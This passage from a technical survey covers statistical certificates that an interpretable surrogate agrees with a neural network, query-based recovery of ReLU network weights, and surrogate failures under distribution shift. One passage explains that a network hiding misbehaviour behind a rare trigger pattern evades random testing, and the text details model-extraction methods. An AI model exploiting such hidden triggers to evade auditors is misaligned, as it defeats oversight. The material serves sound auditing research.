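For example, we can convert MNIST images to black and white and fit a decision tree of depth 6 to B's outputs. A full tree has 63 splits, each of which tests one of 784 pixels, and 64 leaves, each of which assigns one of ten digits. This includes smaller trees, since all the leaves below a split can assign the same digit. There are at most 784⁶³ × 10⁶⁴ such trees, so ln|G| is about 567, and adding ln(20) gives 570.

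| Queries, all in agreement | Limit with fresh queries | Limit with the fitting queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.057 |
| 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ |

Reusing the queries makes the limit 190 times weaker, so it is usually better to split them. With half a million queries for fitting and half a million for testing, the limit is 6 in a million if the test finds no disagreements.

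A tree this small probably disagrees with B on some images. In that case, Hoeffding's bound with the same correction adds 1.7 percentage points to the observed disagreement rate for a million reused queries, compared with 0.12 points for a million fresh ones.

Langford's version of the bound can give simple surrogates a tighter limit. It lets the analyst assign each surrogate a weight P in advance, with weights that add up to at most 1, and replaces ln|G| with ln(1/P). If the weights follow the length of a surrogate's description, a 100-bit rule list has a penalty of only 69, which gives a limit of 7 × 10⁻⁵ after a million queries. Langford proves that nobody can improve this bound much without further information, though it can still be very pessimistic in some cases, such as when all the candidates are nearly the same.

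Knowing the network's weights can remove the penalty altogether. *Towards a theory of model distillation* (Boix-Adserà, 2024) considers a fitter who knows the network but not the query distribution. If the surrogate class can match every network in the source class as closely as desired, on the order of ln(1/δ)/ε samples are enough to find a surrogate with a disagreement rate below ε, however large the two classes are. The theorem doesn't supply a fast algorithm, and a depth-6 tree can't match most networks that closely. When perfect imitation is impossible, finding the best available surrogate may take many more samples, and in some cases no finite number is enough.

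Certifying agreement with the same data used to fit the surrogate can give a very loose bound. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) fitted a compressed surrogate to a version of the language model GPT-2 that rated product reviews, and used some of the same reviews to certify the agreement. Their upper bound on GPT-2's average loss was 0.152, out of a maximum of 0.18, while the loss on test data was 0.010. The penalty for the surrogate's size appears twice in their bound, so the fitting favoured small surrogates over accurate ones.

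### Fitting and testing in rounds

Many methods alternate between testing a surrogate and repairing it. *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this for networks that classify sequences of numbers. Its surrogates are small state machines that can store a few numbers and compare them with later ones. When a surrogate fails a test, the method uses the inputs that exposed the failure to fit the next one. It tests each new surrogate on a fresh random sample, so the certificate does not rely on the earlier counterexamples.

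In the experiments, a surrogate passes if it disagrees with the network on at most 30 of 600 samples. By Hoeffding's bound, one such pass shows at least 90% agreement with 95% confidence. The exact binomial bound would give about 93% agreement. But each round is another chance for a bad surrogate to pass by luck. Over ten rounds, the guaranteed confidence drops to 50%, since the ten 5% risks can add up. Hong and colleagues' remedy is to divide the permitted risk among the rounds, which for ten rounds takes 1,060 samples per round instead of 600.

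### Queries that someone chose

An analyst with only 10,000 queries may not want to use them on typical inputs, where the surrogate is almost certainly right. But choosing the inputs makes a simple count of disagreements misleading. Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues point out in *Active Testing* (2021) that testing a model where it is least certain tends to overestimate its error, because those inputs are harder than average. A search that settles in an easy part of the input space tends to underestimate it.

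Weighting removes this bias. Suppose we have a million unlabelled digits, and the surrogate is close to changing its answer on 10,000 of them. We query a random 5,000 of these doubtful digits and a random 5,000 of the rest. If we find 200 disagreements among the doubtful digits and 5 among the others, the raw rate is 2.05%. But the doubtful digits are only 1% of the pool, so the weighted estimate is 0.01 × 4% + 0.99 × 0.1%, or about 0.14%. Seven tenths of that estimate comes from five disagreements, so it is less certain than one would expect from 205 disagreements.

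A more flexible method picks one input at a time and uses earlier answers to decide where to look next. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021) introduced weights for this case, and Kossen and colleagues apply them to testing. If the pool has P inputs, the budget is N queries, and the tester picked the m-th input with probability q_m from those still available, that input gets the weight

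v_m = 1 + (P − N)/(P − m) × (1/((P − m + 1)q_m) − 1).

The mean of the weighted disagreements is then correct on average over many repetitions. When every remaining input has the same chance of being drawn, all the weights are 1 and the formula becomes a simple count.

Ideally, the tester picks inputs in proportion to their expected error, but the tester has to guess that error. A bad guess makes the estimate noisy, but it stays unbiased as long as every input has some chance of selection. In *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026) ensure this by mixing in a small amount of uniform sampling. They also reduce the noise by using a second model that takes little compute to predict the error on every input in the pool. From each observed error, they subtract a multiple of the amount by which the predicted error for that input exceeds the pool average.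 These corrections average to zero, so they add no bias. If the weighted errors and the corrections have a correlation of 0.9, the best multiple cuts the variance by 81%.

Margins of error are harder to obtain with active testing than with random sampling. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) notes that earlier work offered no way to estimate the error from a single run, and proposes one. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues prove that their confidence intervals become accurate as the number of queries grows, whereas the binomial limit is valid for any number of queries. The plain weighted estimate also has the defect Langford warned about, which is that both the estimate and its apparent variance are zero if the two models agree on every query.

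Setting aside part of the budget for ordinary random queries is therefore a simpler way to get a certificate. If half of N queries are random and all of those agree, the limit is 6/N, regardless of the results from the other half.

Synthesised inputs, such as random noise or altered digits, usually can't be weighted to estimate average agreement, because the weights depend on how likely each input is under the query distribution, and nobody has a formula for the probability of a handwritten digit. These inputs are still useful for fitting a surrogate and for finding counterexamples.

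### Disagreements too rare to find

The zero-failure calculation also works in reverse. If two models disagree with probability p, a tester who wants to find at least one disagreement with confidence 1 − η needs (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ η, which takes about

N = ln(1/η) / p

random queries. At 95% confidence this is 3/p, so a one-in-a-million disagreement takes three million queries to find. The fourth neuron in the small network, which affects 5 in ten million inputs, takes six million.

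Whether such rare disagreements matter depends on how often people use the model. If a million queries reveal no disagreements, the true rate could still be almost 3 in a million. A postal service that reads a billion digits a year could then have nearly 3,000 disagreements in that time. The harm each one does also matters, since a misread postcode is much less serious than a wrong drug dose.

Deliberately hidden behaviour can be far rarer. Suppose a network misbehaves only when 100 particular pixels show a particular black-and-white pattern. The chance that a uniformly random black-and-white image contains that pattern is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Finding it with 95% confidence would take about 4 × 10³⁰ random queries, far more than the 10²¹ that the largest budget allows. Someone who knows the pattern can trigger the behaviour with a single query. A certificate for the average therefore offers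 no protection against a person who picks the inputs, and it does not apply to a different query distribution.

### Three measures, three verdicts

The result also depends on how one measures the difference between the models. On the unit square, the rule list for the small network with the fourth neuron looks very accurate by the first two measures below and very inaccurate by the third.

| Measure | Result for the rule list |
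|---|---|
| Disagreement rate, with a tolerance of zero | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Share of the network's variation that the surrogate explains | 99.985% |
| Largest error | 10, where the network returns 11 |

For classifiers, the usual measure is *label agreement*, the share of inputs on which both models predict the same class. It doesn't measure the models' confidence. But when both models predict the same class, they are both right or both wrong, so their error rates can differ by at most the disagreement rate.

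Bazinet and colleagues use this to certify networks whose accuracy is hard to bound directly. They find a surrogate with a low upper limit on its error, then add an upper limit on its disagreement with the network. For one MNIST network with a test error of 0.50%, the surrogate's error limit was 2.45%, and adding the disagreement limit raised the total to 3.45%, with 99% confidence. A rival method that divides the input space into pieces gave a limit of 86.55%, not much better than the 90% error of random guessing. The surrogate method did much less well on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, where it gave a limit of 35.1% for a network with a test error of 5.8%.

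*Mean squared error* accounts for the size of each difference, but a few huge errors can dominate it. Hoeffding's bound applies only if the squared error has a known maximum, and the number of queries grows with the square of that maximum. If squared errors can reach 100, estimating their mean to within 0.01 takes about 180 million queries rather than 18,400. For similar reasons, Bazinet and colleagues modify a standard loss so that it can't exceed about 9.2.

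A surrogate can also have a small squared error relative to the network and still predict real outcomes much less accurately. Eshbaugh's insurance surrogate had a fidelity score of 92%, but it explained only 67% of the variation in actual costs, compared with the network's 87%. If the standard deviation of the costs is 1, the network's typical (root-mean-square) error is √0.13, or 0.36. If the network's predictions have 87% of the variance of the costs, the surrogate typically differs from the network by √(0.08 × 0.87), or 0.26. In the worst case these add up to 0.62, and the surrogate would explain only 61% of the variation in costs. A fidelity score of 92% therefore could not guarantee that the surrogate would predict costs better than the ordinary regression, which explained 78%.

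A surrogate can have the same agreement score where it predicts better than the network and where it predicts worse. Eshbaugh's surrogate for Californian house prices was about equally faithful to the network in the middle of the income range and in the top tenth. In the middle, its typical error in predicting prices was 0.72, well above the network's 0.52. In the top tenth, where the network had no training data, the surrogate did better, with an error of 0.84 against 0.93. Finding out which model predicts better requires comparing both with real outcomes.

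Global fidelity requires a small worst-case error, and random sampling can't bound that error without further assumptions. In *Learning ReLU networks to high uniform accuracy is intractable*, Berner, Grohs and Voigtlaender (2022) give the example of a network fitted to 1,000 samples of a wavy curve. Its average error was 0.0028, but its largest error was 0.19, almost 70 times as much.

They also prove a lower limit on the number of queries that any method, adaptive or not, needs to reconstruct every ReLU network of a given shape to within a stated error on every input. For networks with A's ten inputs and four layers of weights, all weights and constants at most 2 in size, and a permitted error of 1/1024, the limit is about 4 × 10⁴⁴ queries. The earlier grid of 10¹⁵ queries for A relied on a maximum slope of 1, but weights of this size allow far steeper networks. If only the mean squared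 error has to be small, the number of samples need not grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

A surrogate can also be built for one measure and judged by another. In *EXPLAINREDUCE*, Seppäläinen, Guo and Puolamäki (2025) build global surrogates from a few simple local models. They treat the share of inputs whose error is within a tolerance and the average error as separate goals, and offer a third goal that balances the two.

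### How to report the result

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report the uncertainty and the scope of every explanation. For a certificate of average agreement, this means giving the source of the inputs, the number of queries and disagreements, the measure, and the confidence level. Readers also need to know that both models were final before the test, or how many surrogates the analyst tried on the same queries. A report on a surrogate of B might put it like this:

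Both models were final before sampling began. The surrogate and the network output the same digit for all 1,000,000 images drawn independently from the sorting office's March scans, so with 95% confidence they disagree on fewer than 3 in a million images from that source. This does not guarantee agreement on any single image or on images from other sources.

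## Recovering a network with far fewer queries than regions

Network B can have up to 1.8 × 10⁵⁷ activation regions, but it has only 59,008 weights and 202 biases. These 59,210 parameters determine B's output in every region, including those no query has reached. Someone who could work out the parameters from queries would not need to query most of the regions.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights and biases | 9,089 | 59,210 | 4,722,432 |
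| Activation regions | about 10¹⁶ (estimate) | 10¹⁹ to 10⁵⁷ | 4 × 10⁷⁴⁸ |
| Numbers that describe one region's function | 11 | 7,850 | 590,592 |

### How regions share weights

On any one region, B's slopes are the entries of the matrix product

W₄ D₃ W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁.

Each W is the weight matrix of one layer. Each D is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every neuron in its layer that is on and a 0 for every neuron that is off. The weight matrices are the same in all regions, and moving to a neighbouring region changes one entry of one D.

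In the small network from the beginning, the third neuron switches along the diagonal, which separates three pairs of regions. Crossing it changes the output from x + y to 1, from x to 1 − y, or from y to 1 − x. Each crossing subtracts the same function, x + y − 1, which is the third neuron's weighted sum. An affine function of two inputs has three coefficients, so three queries in each region of one pair are enough to find this change. These six queries therefore also determine how the output changes between the regions of the other two pairs.

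### What the boundaries reveal

Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, prove that someone who can only run a network can often work out its layers, weights and biases from the inputs where its slope jumps.

The equation of a first-layer neuron's hyperplane gives the neuron's weights and bias up to a common factor. A later neuron's boundary can bend only where it meets an earlier neuron's boundary, and Rolnick and Körding prove that it always bends there. When two boundaries cross, the one that bends belongs to the later layer, and if neither bends, the two neurons are in the same layer. The size of the bend depends on the weight between the two neurons, because the earlier neuron's contribution appears or disappears there.

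Queries cannot reveal properties of the weights that do not affect the function. For example, reordering the neurons within a layer does not change the function, and neither does doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights. Someone who only wants to compare functions does not need to know these properties.

Rolnick and Körding expect the number of queries needed to recover the first layer to grow like n × H × log n₁, where n is the number of inputs, H is the total number of hidden neurons and n₁ is the width of the first layer. About log n₁ random lines should together cross every first-layer boundary at least once. Each line crosses roughly H boundaries, and measuring a boundary at one crossing takes on the order of n queries. For B the product is about 630,000, leaving aside an unknown constant factor. That is about 12 queries for each of the first layer's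 50,240 weights and biases, and it is within a budget of a million queries. The argument is heuristic, but in their experiments the number of queries grew in proportion to the width of the first layer. They give no such estimate for deeper layers, where the number of queries depends on how the boundaries cross.

Their theorem makes several assumptions:

- The network is fully connected and returns exact numerical outputs.
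- Any two neighbouring activation regions have different affine functions.
- If two neurons are connected, their boundaries meet somewhere.
- The weights are generic.

The version of B that always returns a constant violates the second assumption, and no number of queries could reveal its first-layer weights. Violations of the third assumption can be harmless. For example, if an earlier neuron is off whenever a later one is on, a small change to the weight between them doesn't affect the output.

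The theorem applies to networks of any depth, but Rolnick and Körding's experiments covered only the first two layers. They recovered the first layer of networks with two, three and four hidden layers, and the second layer of networks with two. Some of these networks had learned to classify MNIST digits. Every hidden layer except the one being recovered had only ten neurons. The method sometimes left a small fraction of the second-layer weights unknown, and it fails if the network's owner adds noise to the outputs.

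### Guarantees for one and two hidden layers

*Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries* (Chen, Klivans and Meka, 2021) gives a method for approximating any network with one hidden layer, however its neurons are arranged. The method builds a second network whose average squared difference from the original is at most ε when the inputs follow a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The number of queries is polynomial, meaning that it grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of inputs, the number of neurons, the size of the weights and 1/ε.

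The copy is only approximate because some networks contain clusters of nearly identical neurons, which no reasonable number of queries can distinguish. Chen and colleagues show that a much smaller set of neurons can replace such a cluster with little effect on the average error.

Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, prove exact recovery under a mild condition on the weights. For one hidden layer of n₁ neurons and n inputs, the number of queries is at most a constant times

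n₁ × n + n₁ × log(1/δ),

where δ measures how well separated the network's kinks are. Almost every network satisfies the condition for some δ. Since only the logarithm of δ matters, the kinks can be extremely close together without adding much to the cost.

A jump in slope does not show which side of the boundary the neuron is active on. Daniely and Granot avoid this problem with the identity max(0, t) = t + max(0, −t). If a neuron in the copy is active on the wrong side, an extra affine term corrects the output.

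For network C, n₁ × n is about 2.4 million. Even if δ is as small as 2⁻⁷⁶⁸, the second term is no larger than n₁ × n, so a constant times a few million queries is enough to recover one of C's outputs exactly on all 4 × 10⁷⁴⁸ regions. But this requires choosing C's inputs freely, which someone who can only send text to the language model around C cannot do.

Daniely and Granot also prove that polynomially many queries are enough to exactly recover some networks with two hidden layers. (The "three-layer" in their title counts the output layer.) The first hidden layer must be no wider than the input, and every change in a first-layer neuron's value must change the output. Most networks meet the second requirement if the second hidden layer is at least 3.5 times as wide as the first.

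Neither A nor B qualifies, because both have three hidden layers. A would still fail without its third layer, because its first layer has 64 neurons and only ten inputs. Without its third layer, B would meet the first requirement, but its two remaining layers have the same width, so it might not meet the second.

### Neurons that almost never switch

All of these methods need to find inputs on both sides of a neuron's boundary. If a neuron is off for only one input in a billion, a million random queries will probably never find it off. Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, examine how often this happens in deep networks. In the hard-label setting, the network returns only a class name, such as "7", and no scores.

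Under a stated query distribution, a neuron is ε-persistent if it is off with probability at most ε, and ε-dead if it is on with probability at most ε. If ε is below 1/N, a tester with N queries is unlikely to see both states of such a neuron.

In 2025, Carlini and colleagues published a hard-label method that needs only polynomially many queries, but it relies on making every neuron switch between active and inactive within the query budget. Ito and colleagues trained ten networks, five on MNIST and five on Fashion-MNIST, each with 20 layers and 256 neurons per hidden layer. They recorded the neurons' states on 10⁹ Gaussian inputs and found that the probability of the rarest state in each layer fell exponentially with depth. If that probability halved with every layer, for example, ten more layers would multiply the number of queries needed to observe the rarest state by about a thousand.

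The experiment shows that random inputs can leave parts of a deep network unexplored even when the query budget is very large. It does not identify which neurons are persistent for real images, because persistence depends on the query distribution and Gaussian noise looks nothing like a digit.

Overlooking a dead neuron does little harm because its output is zero, but a persistent neuron affects every neuron it feeds into. When Ito and colleagues left one persistent neuron out of the ninth layer, more data improved their estimates of the tenth layer's weights only up to a point. The remaining error was smaller in wider networks but did not disappear.

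Their remedy uses the fact that a neuron that is always on passes its weighted sum through ReLU unchanged. Its contribution therefore merges with the affine map of the next layer and can be measured there. If a layer has one such neuron, this reveals its weights up to a factor, but not its sign or bias. If there are several, the method recovers only the span of their weight vectors (the set of all their linear combinations), not the individual vectors.

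The first two neurons of the small network are persistent on the unit square, and there they affect the output only through the sum x + y. Queries from the square therefore cannot show that there are two neurons rather than one. A model that treats them as permanently on computes

x + y − max(0, x + y − 1),

which is exactly the rule list from the beginning, perfect on the square but not outside it.

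Ito and colleagues tested the remedy on MNIST networks with 1, 2 and 13 persistent neurons in the fourth layer. The recovered space matched the true one to within an angle of about 10⁻⁸. If a network has n neurons that are ε-persistent and m that are ε-dead, the recovered model is correct on a new input from the same distribution with probability at least 1 − (n + m)ε. With 13 persistent neurons and an ε of 10⁻⁹, it would disagree with the original on at most 1.3 inputs in 100 million. This does not establish global fidelity, because the recovered model could still be badly wrong on those inputs.

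The guarantee assumes measurements without numerical error, and the paper leaves open whether the method would work with realistic rounding.

### Precision and architecture

Recovery depends on small differences between outputs, which rounding can hide. Abad, Carlet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Probes*, reduce the effect of rounding by using all of a network's outputs. When a first-layer neuron switches, each output's slope changes by a multiple of that neuron's weight vector. B has ten outputs, so each switch provides ten measurements of the same vector without extra queries.

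Their basic method takes 1,570 queries per neuron for a network with 784 inputs, besides those that locate the boundary. It uses 785 queries on each side of the boundary, one for each coefficient of an affine function. At that rate, the 64 neurons in B's first layer would take about 100,000 queries, or two per parameter in that layer.

With 64-bit arithmetic, the recovered weights were almost exact. With 32-bit arithmetic and trained networks, the largest error in a neuron's weights and bias was typically 0.0008 (after scaling the weight vector to length 1). An earlier method that uses a single output had five times the error and used four times as many queries. With 16-bit arithmetic, neither method was much use on trained networks, because the recovered weight vectors were typically about 50° from the true ones. Abad and colleagues tested only this step, not the recovery of a whole network,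 and only on networks with one hidden layer of 8 or 32 neurons.

Existing query-based methods usually need 64-bit arithmetic and small or simple ReLU networks, often contracting ones, whose layers get narrower from input to output. Many networks in practical use run on 16-bit arithmetic. In *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) studied larger convolutional networks of this kind and concluded that the existing methods do not apply to them. C is not contracting, because its hidden layer is four times as wide as its input. Daniely and Granot's theorem still applies to C in exact arithmetic, but it does not show that anyone could recover C in practice.

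### Small networks that queries cannot find out

The exact-recovery theorems leave out some networks, and these can be very small. Chen and colleagues give an example with one input and three neurons:

F(x) = max(0, x − a) + max(0, x − a − δ) − max(0, 2x − 2a − δ).

This function is zero except between a and a + δ, where it rises to δ/2 and falls back to zero. Every query outside this interval returns zero, so finding the bump takes on the order of 1/δ queries. Daniely and Granot exclude such cases by requiring that no two pieces of the function along an input axis have the same formula. This function violates that requirement because it is zero on both sides of the bump.

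The guarantee of Chen and colleagues covers this network because, when the weights are small, a narrow bump is also low and hardly affects the average error. With large weights, a narrow bump can be tall enough to affect it substantially. If δ is one millionth and we multiply the output by a billion, the peak rises to 500 and the mean squared value over an interval of length 1 is about 0.08. Finding the bump still takes about a million queries, so the query count in the guarantee has to grow with the size of the weights.

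Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), in *Finite Probes Suffice*, use similar bumps to prove that no finite set of queries identifies every ReLU network with three hidden neurons. Whatever inputs between 0 and 1 one chooses, there are two different networks of this size that agree on all of them. (Random samples can still establish average agreement.)

Networks with analytic activations such as tanh and SiLU cannot contain a hidden bump of this kind, because an analytic function cannot be zero on an interval and non-zero elsewhere. Sarangi and colleagues prove that almost any 2q + 1 queries determine the function of an analytic network with q parameters. A network of B's size with tanh in place of ReLU would therefore need at most 118,421 queries. However, the theorem assumes exact outputs and doesn't provide a fast way to find the parameters. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) gives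 a recovery method for a different class, multi-layer networks built from convex polynomials, where the number of inputs affects only the difficulty of recovering the first layer.

With several inputs, a ReLU network needs two hidden layers to make a bump that is limited in every direction, because the kinks of a single layer run along entire hyperplanes. For n inputs, 2n + 1 extra neurons are enough:

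1. Choose a centre c and a size r.
2. Use two first-layer neurons per input to compute the distances |x₁ − c₁|, …, |xₙ − cₙ|.
3. Use one second-layer neuron to compute max(0, r − |x₁ − c₁| − … − |xₙ − cₙ|).

The result is zero outside a diamond-shaped cell of volume (2r)ⁿ/n!, and an output weight of 1/r scales its peak to 1. In A, this takes 21 extra neurons, plus one in the third layer to pass the value on. If r is 0.1, the cell fills about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the cube where all inputs lie between 0 and 1.

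Suppose someone adds this bump to A and picks its centre at random in the cube. As with the narrow spike described earlier, even an adaptive method makes the same queries as it would on A alone until one lands in the cell, so those queries don't depend on where the cell is. Each has a chance of at most v of landing in the cell, where v is the cell's share of the cube. The chance that any of N queries finds the bump is therefore at most N × v, or about 1 in 35,000 for a billion queries.

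In B, even a wide, gentle bump can be practically impossible to find this way. If r is 0.5, the output changes by at most 2 per unit of change in any one pixel, but the cell fills less than 10⁻¹⁹³⁰ of the cube's volume, so even 10²¹ queries would almost certainly miss it.

A network with few parameters can therefore still require many queries. The gap between parameters and queries is even larger in the worst-case bound of Berner and colleagues. With the same limits on weights and error as before, but 15 inputs, seven layers of weights and hidden layers of up to 45 neurons, the bound rises to 10¹⁶⁰ queries, although each of these networks has at most about 11,000 parameters.

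Ordinary training may rarely produce bumps like these, and the successful experiments suggest that many trained networks are much easier to recover than the worst case. But queries alone cannot show that a particular network is one of the easy ones, because a recovered copy that matches the original on every query so far may still lack one of its bumps.

### A copy is not an interpretable surrogate

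A perfect copy of B has global fidelity, but it has the same 59,210 numbers as B and is no easier to read. It could still help a tester check a surrogate by providing a set of weights, but only if the tester doesn't already have B's weights.

The recovery theorems also depend on the copy having the same kind of structure as the original, so they do not apply when the copy is a decision tree. For example, a network that returns the sum of its ten inputs on the unit cube is affine there, and someone who knows this can find its 11 coefficients with 11 queries. A decision tree with a constant output in each leaf needs about 10¹⁷ leaves to match the network to within 0.1 everywhere on the cube, even though the network has only one linear region there. Each leaf covers a box in which the sum can vary by at most 0.2, so the box's ten side lengths add up to at most 0.2 and its volume is at most 0.02¹⁰,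 or about 10⁻¹⁷.

A linear formula would be a perfect surrogate for this network and easy to read. The number of queries needed to recover a network is therefore a poor guide to how large a faithful tree must be. It also does not show that a tree matching B on a million queries will match B elsewhere. B's weights link its behaviour in different regions, but the tree's answers in different leaves need not be related.

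## Checking agreement away from the sampled inputs

The sorting office's certificate covers images from its March scans. If the office buys a new scanner in April or takes over another town's post, the surrogate and the network stay the same, but their disagreement rate can change. Any increase depends on how much more often the new source produces images on which they disagree.

### The density-ratio bound

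Let P be the distribution that the test queries came from and Q the distribution of the new inputs. Suppose that no set of inputs becomes more than c times as likely, so that Q(S) ≤ c × P(S) for every set S. One such set is D, the inputs on which the surrogate and the network differ by more than the tolerance. The old disagreement rate is P(D) and the new one is Q(D), so

new disagreement rate ≤ c × old disagreement rate.

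If the old rate is 0.1% and c is 50, the new rate is at most 5%. It reaches 5% only if every disagreement becomes 50 times as likely, so the true increase is usually smaller.

c would be 50 if letters from abroad made up 2% of the March scans and the office then sorted only those letters. A limit of 3 in a million on the March scans would become 150 in a million for the letters from abroad. In general, narrowing the inputs to a group with share s of the old distribution gives c = 1/s.

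To use the bound to guarantee a disagreement rate below 1% on the letters from abroad, the tester needs a March rate below 0.02%, which takes about 15,000 queries without a disagreement. Testing 300 letters from abroad directly, also without a disagreement, gives the same guarantee.

The value of c can also grow very quickly with the number of inputs. If A's ten inputs are independent and no value of any of them becomes more than 1.5 times as likely, c is at most 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. With 784 independent inputs, the same factor allows a c of about 10¹³⁸, and even a factor of 1.01 allows about 2,400. Pixels are not independent, but a small change to all of them at once, such as a brighter lamp in the scanner, can still make c very large. The tester also cannot establish c from samples alone, because the set whose probability grows most may be too rare to appear in the old sample, and so has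 to know something about how the inputs changed.

If a set has probability zero under the old input distribution and positive probability under the new one, no value of c works and the bound gives no limit. This happens when the small network's inputs move from the unit square to the larger square, and the rule list's disagreement rate rises from zero to about 70%. When the inputs move from the larger square to the unit square, c is 4.

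A surrogate may remain faithful on inputs that the original sampling could not produce. Eshbaugh's housing surrogate was fitted without incomes from either end of the range, but its fidelity fell only at the lower end.

The same argument applies to average squared error. In *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, Burger (2026) writes the error over a neighbourhood as an average of the errors in its parts, weighted by each part's probability. If no weight grows by more than a factor of c, the average also grows by at most a factor of c.

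Burger's experiment shows how loose the bound can be. It used a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 neurons. Burger picked 50 inputs where the network was nearly undecided between two classes, fitted a simple surrogate around each, and tested it on random inputs from a normal distribution centred there. The average squared difference between the predicted probabilities was 0.0536 overall and about twice that, 0.1094, within a distance of 0.3 from the centre. Only about 4.4% of the test inputs fall that close, so c is about 23 and the bound allows any error up to the maximum of 1.

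These surrogates most need to be accurate near the centre. Overall, their squared error was on average 74% lower than if they had always predicted the same probability, but near the centre it was only 26% lower.

### Simplified models on new kinds of input

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) ran an early controlled test of this problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They trained small transformers on strings of balanced brackets, such as ([]{}), with 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

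It finds this bracket by comparing vectors of 32 numbers, which determine how much attention each position pays to earlier ones. Friedman and colleagues simplified this step in three ways:

- *Dimensionality reduction* keeps only the few directions in which the vectors vary most.
- *Clustering* replaces each vector with the nearest of a small set of typical vectors.
- *One-hot attention* makes each position attend only to the earlier position with the highest score.

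They fitted the first two to 1,000 training strings. The third needs no data.

The simplified model, reduced to four dimensions, matched the original's predictions nearly 100% of the time on strings whose arrangement of opening and closing brackets had occurred in training. On new arrangements, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model disagreed with it much more often. When the nesting went deeper than in training, the original was right about 75% of the time. A simplified model with eight dimensions did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often still succeeded. Judging the original by these simplified models would therefore have underestimated it.

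One-hot attention led to the opposite mistake. It matched the original closely on every test except the one with deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate than the original.

Friedman and colleagues then trained larger transformers to predict the next character of Java functions and tested them on JavaScript, PHP and Go. They simplified one part of the attention mechanism at a time and measured how often the simplified model agreed with the original on characters that the original predicted correctly. Agreement was consistently lower in the new languages. The gap was largest for a part that helps the model copy words from earlier in the function. When they reduced its vectors from 64 dimensions to 16, agreement on repeated words was 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the new languages. Gaps were smaller for spaces and keywords, which the model can often predict from nearby characters.

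Some shifts did not visibly lower agreement. It was no lower on Java functions nested more deeply than those in training. It also did not drop for a model that translates written commands into actions when the verb "jump" appeared in combinations the model had not seen. Earlier work found that models that do well on this test represent "jump" much like other verbs, so a simplification fitted to those verbs probably suits "jump" too.

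A likely reason for the gaps is that dimensionality reduction drops directions that vary little in the fitting data, and the model may depend on those directions for new inputs. If so, fitting the simplification on some of the new inputs should help, though the reduction can still drop an important feature if it varies too little.

### Later evidence from language models

Studies from 2026 found similar failures in other kinds of simplified model. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) examined circuits, small sets of a model's internal connections that reproduce its behaviour on a task when the rest are disabled. They wrote several variants of each of four tasks, including addition and remembering which object is in which box. For each pair of related variants, they found a circuit on each variant and tested it on the other.

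Of 136 such pairs across three language models, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one and 7 in neither. On a scale where 0 is no better than an empty circuit and 1 matches the full model, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on the first position and 0.27 on the eighth. When the task was only to continue a repeated sequence, all nine pairs transferred in both directions.

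A circuit for addition scored −0.17 on the box task, and a circuit for the box task scored 0.12 on addition. Fitting a single circuit of the same size on an equal mix of both tasks helped. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as good as the specialised circuits. But it contained parts of both mechanisms, so interpreting it as a single mechanism would misrepresent the model.

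*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies transcoders. A transcoder imitates a feed-forward block, the kind of component that network C represents, using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Lim and colleagues measured the mismatch between the main directions in the transcoder's dictionary and those in the block's real output. Compared with the kind of text used for fitting, the mismatch was 1.35 to 1.69 times as large on financial filings and on prompts designed to elicit false statements, but only 1.05 to 1.13 times as large on web text from after the model's training period.

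About 2,000 recorded activations from the new source were enough to repair much of the damage. For the language model GPT-2 on the prompts that elicit false statements, substituting the original transcoder changed the prediction loss by 0.047. After the repair, the change was 0.001.

Replacing many components at once is harder, even on ordinary text. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a method that replaces all of a language model's feed-forward blocks with related components. The method can match the original model exactly on any one prompt by copying its attention patterns and adding correction terms for that prompt. But when the components replace the original activations completely, the model's top prediction stays the same on only about 50% of prompts from a large text collection.

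Decision trees raise a related problem. *ShapShift* (2026), which examines why a network's average prediction differs between two populations, compares surrogate trees grown in the usual way with trees grown specifically to explain that difference. The specialised trees did moderately better on home-loan data and much better on diabetes data.

*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence from 270 models trained to classify bracket strings. The models' internal behaviour on familiar strings helped predict which rule they would follow on unfamiliar ones, sometimes even when a model did not rely on that internal structure to apply the rule. Studying a network on familiar inputs can therefore suggest what it will do elsewhere, but this pattern was found across many models trained on the same task, so it does not certify any one surrogate.

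### A blinded audit of clinical models

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, tested how much an auditor can find through queries alone. Using data from a trial of 19,435 stroke patients, they trained four kinds of model (logistic regression, gradient-boosted trees, an additive model called an explainable boosting machine, and a neural network) for each of two outcomes. They then made three flawed copies of each of these eight models, which gave 24 flawed models and 8 clean ones.

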